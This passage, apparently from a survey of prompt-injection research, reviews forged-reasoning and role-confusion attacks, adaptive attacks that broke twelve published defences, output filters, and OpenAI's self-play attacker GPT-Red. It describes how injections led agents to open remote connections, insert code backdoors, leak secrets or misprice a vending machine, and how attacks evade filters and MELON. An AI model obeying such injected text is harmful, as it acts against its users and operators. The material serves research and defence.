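These models all date from 2025. According to the write-up, the leading closed models of 2026 can mostly resist forged reasoning. The section on GPT-Red covers the fall in its success rate on newer OpenAI models.

### Removing the style

To separate the effect of the forgeries' style from that of their content, Ye and colleagues had the second model rewrite each one in more ordinary language while keeping the argument. The forgeries' average success rate across the six models fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, their average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%, perhaps because they exaggerated its style.

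This is good evidence that style matters, and success also closely tracked the probe's reasoning scores. Among 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, half with the original style and half without it, those in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time and those in the highest-scoring group 90%. But a rewrite by a language model can change more than style. A more ordinary paragraph may also be less forceful, or may make the harmful request easier to recognise.

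Ye and colleagues also tried smaller edits on gpt-oss-20b. Turning the fragmentary sentences into standard prose cut success from 61% to 26%, and replacing a two-word phrase cut it to 42%. These figures don't fully agree with the rest of the paper. The starting rate of 61% equals the average for all six models, but this model's own rate is above 80% elsewhere in the paper. The reasoning score after full rewriting is 20% here but 29% in the main text. The ranking of the edits by effect is probably more reliable than the exact size of each effect.

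Ordinary prompt injections have no single user style to remove, so Ye and colleagues varied the text around a fixed command. They wrote 212 wrappers. Some explicitly claimed that the command came from the user, while others attributed it to a tool or to nobody. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The command never changed, so its wording can't explain the difference. The user score also predicted success among wrappers that claimed the same source. In the paper's regression, a rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

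The scores predict less well outside these attacks. In 160 cases where a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction, Ye and colleagues used the ratio of system score to user score to predict which one gpt-oss-20b would follow. Given one case of each outcome, the ratio ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Role confusion probably contributes to these failures, but other factors must explain much of the variation.

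### Forged reasoning against newer open-weight agents

In November 2026, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reported in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* that forged reasoning still worked on some newer models with public weights. They asked agents to summarise a business document that contained an injection. One attack was designed to make the agent open a connection that would let an outsider run commands on its machine and read secrets. The other was designed to make it insert a backdoor into a software project and publish the altered code. The team ran the agents on an isolated network and judged every transcript by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the agent completed it.

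The researchers tested three versions of each injection, both with and without the tags that normally enclose reasoning. One version was an ordinary set of instructions, and the other two came from reasoning that MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2 had produced when openly asked to do the task. The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 runs, with the connection attack before the slash and the code attack after it.

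| Style of the injection | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax reasoning | 42 / 50 | 8 / 10 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM reasoning | 20 / 14 | 6 / 2 | 16 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| User instructions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Each model was most vulnerable to text in its own style, as expected if role confusion is the cause. The successful attacks were also harder to notice. When MiniMax-M2.5 read tagged text in its own style, about 70% of its final answers did not mention the injection, compared with 2% for tagged user instructions.

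However, a model's own reasoning about a task also includes a plan for carrying it out. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that this plan, rather than the style, may account for part of the effect. The user version also presented the task as a security exercise, which the models may have recognised as a common trick, so the zeros in the last row don't show that every ordinary injection would fail.

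Removing the tags cut the attack's success on MiniMax-M2.5 by about four fifths, so they mattered far more here than Ye and colleagues' results might suggest. The two findings are compatible if the tags in the document reached the model as ordinary text. The tags would then be another claim about the source that an attacker can forge, like the wrappers that attributed a command to the user. If the software instead converted the tags into real role tokens, the attacker could insert those tokens through the document, and the software was at fault as well as the model.

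Deleting anything that looks like a tag from incoming documents is an unreliable defense, according to Illendula and colleagues, because some attacks succeed without tags and the benefit depends on the model. In a separate test, they put short forged thoughts into user messages to try to make three models reveal customer records. Without tags, the attack's success rate fell from 13.4% to 3.8% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 13.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3.8-27B, but on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next it was 10.6% with tags and 11.8% without.

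They add that stripping tags can move leaks into the reasoning, where a filter that reads only the answer would miss them. Judging by their percentages, this happened on only one of the two models they break down. Leaks confined to the reasoning rose from about 18% to 33% on Qwen3.8-27B but fell from about 19% to 11% on GLM-5.3-Flash. Stripping tags takes little effort and evidently helps with some models, so developers have good reason to do it, but not to rely on it.

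### Can training teach an order of authority?

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising attacks, and that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models perceive roles properly. They add that memorisation causes problems even when it works. A model that learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning can't distrust only the forgeries, so it must also distrust its own reasoning, and one that learns to distrust uploads may refuse a user who really wants one. Willison (2026) took the results as confirmation that models cannot distinguish privileged text from untrusted text, but probes of four open-weight models can't support a claim that broad.

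The main alternative is to train models more thoroughly to follow the instruction hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, while a program kept generating new attacks. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, including unfamiliar kinds of conflict and attacks by people. The model also reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, so a model could pass it either by perceiving roles correctly or by memorising attacks.

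Other researchers have trained models to rank instructions by their source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five levels of authority, with tool output at the bottom and no authority to give instructions. Its training data includes many examples of harmless tool output so that the model doesn't learn to treat all tool output as an attack. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about which instruction takes priority before they act, though only for system and user messages. This reasoning could help a model that knows where each instruction came from, but it seems less promising against forged reasoning, which imitates the reasoning the model is supposed to use to resolve the conflict.

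The best evidence against pure memorisation comes from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), which trains two models on conflicts that look nothing like attacks. In one example, the system message asks for the user's message to be placed inside tags, while the user asks for the system message's capital and small letters to be swapped. The training improved results on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts that the models had not seen in training, so the models can't have improved by memorising the wording of attacks. They may still have learned a shortcut based on position, because the system message normally comes first, and Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b identified system text largely by its position. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that training on roles can teach shortcuts of this kind.

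The prediction that defence will remain endlessly piecemeal is plausible but unproven. Hierarchy training makes models more robust, but it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better role perception. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to find out. Researchers could measure the tool score of user-style text inside a tool tag before and after hierarchy training. In the four models Ye and colleagues probed, that score was below 20%. If training raised it close to 100%, and attacks in unfamiliar styles then failed, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to rely on the tags.

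## Twelve published defences tested against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence against prompt injection on a list of known attacks and report how few succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tailored their attacks to each defence. They tested twelve published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. The fourteen authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and the study later appeared at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference.

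### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence, or at least sees how the defended system responds, and keeps changing the attack until it works.

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars, chat, travel bookings and payments. Each scenario pairs a harmless request from the user with a command hidden in something the agent will read. A program checks whether the agent carried out the command. AgentDojo's standard attack wraps every command in the same template. A filter trained to recognise this template will score well, even if attackers who know about the filter can evade it by rewording the command.

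A low attack success rate may also not be due to the defence. AgentDojo's template never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even when Nasr and colleagues gave the model no defence, so a useless defence would also have scored 0% there. Their adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same undefended model.

### Four kinds of defence

Ten of the twelve defences mainly address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model. Nasr and colleagues sort all twelve into four families.

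Prompting defences add text to the model's context. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the outside content to keep the model focused on it. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text.

Training defences change the model itself. MetaSecAlign further trains Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on examples of injected commands to teach it to ignore them.

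Filtering defences use a separate classifier to check the model's inputs or outputs. PIGuard, a small language model, reads each tool's output and removes anything it classifies as an injection before the agent sees it. Microsoft's classifier in the EchoLeak case had much the same function.

Secret-based defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a replacement request, whose wording is kept secret, to summarise what the tools returned. A summary should not require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the command probably came from what the tools returned, and MELON flags it.

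### The attack loop

Every attack in the study used one of four forms of the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses those to update how it produces the next candidates. Nasr and colleagues carefully adapted existing attacks and gave them more computation than usual, and did not claim to have invented a new kind.

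The gradient-based form resembles the attacks on image classifiers, but an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. Instead, the program has to estimate which replacement tokens would make the desired output more likely, try them, and keep the best. This is slow. The standard method, GCG, makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, 256,000 in all, to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable and used it only against RPO. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) reached a similar view in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for a method that used a language model to rewrite the attacks.

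In the reinforcement learning form, a language model writes an attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on each test case, training adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more attacks like the ones that scored well. Against StruQ, a defence based on training, repeating a phrase many times raised the attacking model's score without exposing any real weakness. Because scores can mislead in this way, the researchers checked successful attacks by hand.

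In the search form of the attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best attacks so far, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The attacking model's weights do not change. The grades matter because nearly all early attempts fail, and a pass-or-fail result would not show which ones came close. The search stopped after 800 queries per scenario.

For the last form of attack, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving their attacks.

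Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: to the model's full weights, to the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and to its final output only. For the filters, the search also received the classifier's confidence score. They set no limit on computation in principle, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not provide real security.

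### How the defences did

The table gives results, in per cent, for the defences that the researchers added to ordinary models on AgentDojo. "Tasks completed" is the share of users' requests that the agent fulfilled. The search column counts a scenario as a success if the program found at least one working attack. The static template used one fixed wording per scenario, so part of the difference between the columns comes from the search having more attempts.

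| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

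Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against the two prompting defences against injection rose from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under search. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced even the static attack's success. On GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching, well short of 95%. The undefended rate was 75%, which suggests that Spotlighting helped somewhat there, although Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. They expect a larger search budget to close the gap, which is plausible but untested.

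Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could answer the user. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, since the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO, the prompting defence against jailbreaks, in 98% of cases, and the gradient method succeeded in 96%.

The training defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but search-based attacks raised the rate to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, usually by imitating the developer's instructions, a weakness we would expect from the role confusion experiments. Nasr and colleagues think these defences fail because their developers trained them on a fixed set of attacks. Generating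 new attacks during training, as GPT-Red tries to do, might work better.

Of the filters, PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also blocked much of the content the agent needed. With PIGuard or Protect AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of users' tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. The attacks that got through often read like routine office notes, so a filter that blocked all such notes would be useless in an office. One example was a company policy requiring a file to be deleted after a meeting is moved.

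Against MELON, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacking model had no description of the defence, and in 95% when it had one. The model soon made its command conditional, so that the agent would ignore it when summarising, and the two runs no longer matched. Data Sentinel, the other secret-based defence, instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The attacks redefined the task without interfering with the key. They evaded the detector every time and made the target model perform the wrong classification task with over 80% accuracy.

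People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because it combines the attempts of up to several hundred of them but counts only one run of the program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the program. Most individual submissions failed, especially against OpenAI's models. Nasr and colleagues say that participants beat every challenge, yet they list a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 on a travel task. Both can be correct only if fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded, a rate that rounds to 0.0%.

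These results don't support a ranking of the twelve defences. The researchers kept each defence's original benchmark where they could, so an attack on StruQ succeeded if it got a model to print a chosen phrase, while an attack on PIGuard had to get an agent to take an unauthorised action. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Even the rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because the Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that the filter made impossible and the search results vary a lot from run to run.

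Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside content, because the attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but they provide little evidence about defences that restrict what the agent can do.

### An output filter that did not leak

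In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested a defence that uses ordinary code. They put three secrets, including an access token, into the standing instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters switched off. An attacking program tried to talk the chatbot into revealing them. It sent ten messages per round, kept the best five, and rewrote them for the next round. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations, including one with no defence. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells such testing.

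In short campaigns of 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly good. When the security rules were repeated at both ends of the prompt, for instance, the chatbot leaked nothing worse than a phrase from the instructions. In longer campaigns, it revealed all three secrets after 39 rounds with input screening, 49 with written security rules, 84 with markers around the user's text, 247 with a stated order of priority and 277 with the repeated rules. The worst leak often came suddenly, after many rounds with almost no activity.

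Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is application code that compares each answer with the chatbot's instructions and blocks any answer that contains part of them. Deep and colleagues ran each of these configurations three more times for 500 rounds and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000.

Such a filter has a much easier task than PIGuard. The developer knows the secrets in advance, so the code only has to look for a few exact strings, and it detects a match regardless of what else the text says. There is no such list of forbidden outputs for an agent that sends emails, because the same email to the same person may be exactly what the user wants in one conversation and a theft in another.

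However, the perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers' scoring program, like the filter, detected leaks by searching for exact strings from the instructions. The filter would therefore already have blocked anything the scoring program could count as a leak. If the chatbot had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, both programs would have missed it, and the attacking program would have received a score of zero and no signal that the trick had worked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding and paraphrase can get past both programs, much as an unusual link format got past Microsoft's filter in EchoLeak.

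Their claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs a qualification. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 and a single complete secret scores 0.30, so none of the leaks contained a complete secret. The safest course, which they also recommend, is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions altogether, so that it has none to reveal.

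Agents are hardest to protect when the user has them take their instructions from outside content. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user specifies. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user named the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list". With a request like that, an attacker can add an item to the list that looks no different from the others.

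### Are such attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues' attacks needed little computation, so even criminals with limited resources could run them. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, the median successful search took 14 queries, and the highest median in the whole test was 110. These medians exclude the scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate the typical effort, but a criminal could run even 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues still agree that a defence which stops ordinary attackers is worth having, and they call filters a useful but limited component of a broader defence.

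The objection is stronger for feedback, because someone who emails an injection to a stranger does not see the agent's response, let alone a filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues therefore gave their attacker much less information. It did not know which defence it faced, learned only how often an attack had worked, which a thief could tell from payments arriving in an account, and had six rounds to improve the attack. PIGuard's failure rate still rose from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports a moderate gap on Qwen3-4B, where the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

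Attackers who get no feedback from their target cannot always make up for it by practising on a different model. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and that even attacks tuned on GPT-5 itself succeeded only about 5% of the time. An attacker may therefore need access to the target product, though for a commercial assistant a subscription may be enough.

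Attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios evidently resist even persistent attackers. For a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day, the hundred-attempt figure matters more than the single-attempt one.

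### When the attack fails

A defence that survives an adaptive test has survived one attacker with one method and budget. Unlike a certificate from randomized smoothing, the result doesn't cover untried attacks, and the attack may have failed because it was poorly designed.

*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training defence, used an existing attack program that learns by reinforcement. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. Rather than report a success rate of zero, the paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

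Narisetty and colleagues were similarly careful about Progent, which uses fixed rules to check each of an agent's tool calls. On a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack they wrote for it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the static ones. They tried only one handwritten template and say the result does not establish that Progent is robust.

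Developers may also misjudge their own defences, even when they try to break them. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020 Tramèr and others broke thirteen image-classifier defences that had all passed adaptive tests.

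## Training a model against an automated attacker: GPT-Red

Adversarial training can use a fixed set of attacks, as in the training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. OpenAI instead trained a second language model to keep inventing attacks while the models it attacked learned to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes this attacker and its role in training the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI reports large improvements, but many of its figures measure resistance to GPT-Red itself, so they are weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who work differently.

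### One round of training

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red attacked a varied set of defender models in simulated situations. Each situation specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices, and GPT-Red controls one email in the mailbox. GPT-Red writes that email to try to get money sent to the wrong account. (The Hacker News (2026) lists fraudulent payment instructions among OpenAI's sample attacks, along with stealing cloud credentials and switching off two-factor authentication.) The agent reads the email while doing the task. The training software then checks whether the money went to the wrong account and whether the agent paid the real invoices. It adjusts the weights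 of both models to make behavior that earned a reward more likely.

GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earn theirs for resisting the attack and completing the original task, since an agent could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to read email. OpenAI's announcement gives no formula, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use a simple one for training of this kind:

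r = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the injected command. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent scores 1 if it pays the invoices and ignores the email. It scores 0 if it makes both payments or stops work at the first suspicious sentence.

An attacking model can learn only if some of its attacks do better than others. RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published attackers that He and colleagues studied, write a group of injections for each goal and score each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training signal is the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 injections succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The attack program in *RAISED* had this problem. Self-play probably eases it, because the defenders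 start out weak and improve alongside the attacker. Self-play also makes old attacks stop working, which OpenAI says forced GPT-Red to find stronger and more diverse ones.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors in the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs (post-training follows a model's initial learning from text). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house so that criminals can't use it.

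### How strong the attacker is

To test whether GPT-Red could handle unfamiliar situations, OpenAI copied the environments from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red and human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses for the developer) separately attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

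People had done better than the program in Nasr and colleagues' competition, but that program had no special training. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many attempts GPT-Red or the people made, and a program can easily make more than a person. So the result shows that GPT-Red finds many weaknesses that people miss, but not that it would do better than people given the same number of attempts.

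GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent, made by Andon Labs, that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated copy of the agent, where it could watch the tool calls, and then used the attacks on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attacks probably transferred because the simulated agent closely resembled the real one, unlike the small open models in Hofer and colleagues' tests. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says that new safeguards are being tested.

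### Direct and indirect attacks

An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, exploiting the weakness studied in the role confusion experiments. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. A rate close to 10% would still be a serious weakness. The drop also doesn't show whether Sol has become better at telling where text comes from or has only learned to recognise this type of forgery.

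OpenAI reports that Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injections matter more for an agent that reads other people's emails, and OpenAI published results for those in an August addition to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The attacker controls a single message in both tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on the smaller Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the smallest. Sol therefore failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks as on direct ones. One likely reason is that an agent can't simply ignore an email it needs for its task.

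Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on an older static test, which uses known attacks hidden in content from connected services, so that test alone would not have revealed the 3.77%.

These rates also measure something different from the 84% in the arena. They are the share of queries to the defender that produced a successful attack, whereas the arena figure is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded. If GPT-Red breaks a scenario once in 1,000 queries, the rate per query is 0.1%, but the scenario still counts as broken. The difference between 84% and 0.05% therefore doesn't measure progress.

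### The latest figures from developers

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, more training of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its resistance to indirect attacks was 99.79% per query, up from 96.23% for Sol, and its resistance to direct attacks was 99.99%. The failure rate on indirect attacks, as measured with GPT-Red, fell by a factor of 18.

The security firm Gray Swan tested the same two models with 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions earlier in the year. It estimated that the chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. Measuring success over 15 attempts may narrow the ratio somewhat, but part of Astra's gain may well be specific to attacks like GPT-Red's. Even Gray Swan's test was fairly easy, since the competitions took place months before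 Astra's release and presumably nobody had tailored the attacks to it.

Anthropic reports lower rates for Claude Opus 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the company's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic reports 20.0% for Sol and OpenAI reports 27.0%, so their tests must differ, and Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's figures, while Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. This weakly suggests that Opus 5 is harder to hijack than Astra.

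Google's model cards contained no injection results as of June 2026, according to VentureBeat. The nearest equivalent is a November paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), in which Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. Even so, 13% of attacks on it succeeded when the attacker could make 150 queries, and 34% succeeded at the largest budget. These figures don't show that Gemini is easier to hijack than Claude, because an adaptive attacker with 150 queries is much more dangerous than 15 attempts from an existing collection.

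| Model | Attacks | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | Each query | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Each query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct | Each query | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Each query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, OpenAI's figures | Success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, OpenAI's figures | Success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
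| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, Anthropic's figures | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's figures | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive, *Agent Swarms* paper | Success within 150 queries | 13% |

Other automated attackers still succeed against recent models. In *AutoPI* (2026), three attackers each succeeded in five or six of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, the paper's most robust target.

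### What a thousand attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Sol's failure rate of 0.0005 on direct attacks, 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). At Astra's rate of 0.0021 on indirect attacks, the chance would be about 88%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. An average failure rate of 0.05% could mean that the model fails once in 2,000 attempts in every scenario, or that it fails every time in one scenario out of 2,000 and never in the rest. In the second case, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would have a 0.05% chance of success instead of 39%. A reworded version of a trick that has just failed often fails too, because the model hasn't changed.

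Results for Claude Opus 4.6 lie between these extremes. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, success by the 200th would have been practically certain. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

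Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. They learn from their failures, so a later attempt may be much stronger than the first. An attack that works on one company's agent may work on every agent built on the same model, so a thousand companies could become vulnerable on the same day.

Willison describes a challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email agent running on Opus 4.6. This is impressive, but even if the attempts had been independent, a model that fails 0.05% of the time would have a 5% chance of resisting all of them. Google also suspended an account because too many emails were arriving. A real attacker who needs thousands of attempts risks being noticed in the same way, and the formula ignores this too.

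### When more attacks trained a weaker defence

An attacker that finds more weaknesses can produce a worse defence. In November 2026, He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and exposed both copies to three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. In each copy's worst result among the three, attackers hijacked 19 tasks with the copy trained on PISmith's collection and 11 with the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

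They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked out of 40. The last column is for attacks collected with PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
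| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. The gap between 19 and 11 could also be due to chance. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten, treating the two sets of results as separate samples. The tasks were unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones on which simpler attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B.

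Their explanation is that the attackers repeat themselves. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing that trick everywhere. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

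To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model graded how well the list explained attacks from an outside source. For RL-Hammer and PISmith, the grade stopped rising early in the run, although both kept finding successful attacks. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

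Repetition explains why extra attacks might add little, but less clearly why they would do harm. Repeated attacks may crowd out rarer strategies during training. Or the RL-Hammer copy may have been safer partly because it had become less capable. It completed 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% for the PISmith copy and 62% for the original model, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities. He and colleagues say only that a lack of variety is one likely cause.

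PIPETTE gives the attacking model a bonus for successful attacks that the known strategies don't explain:

bonus = S × (1 − E)

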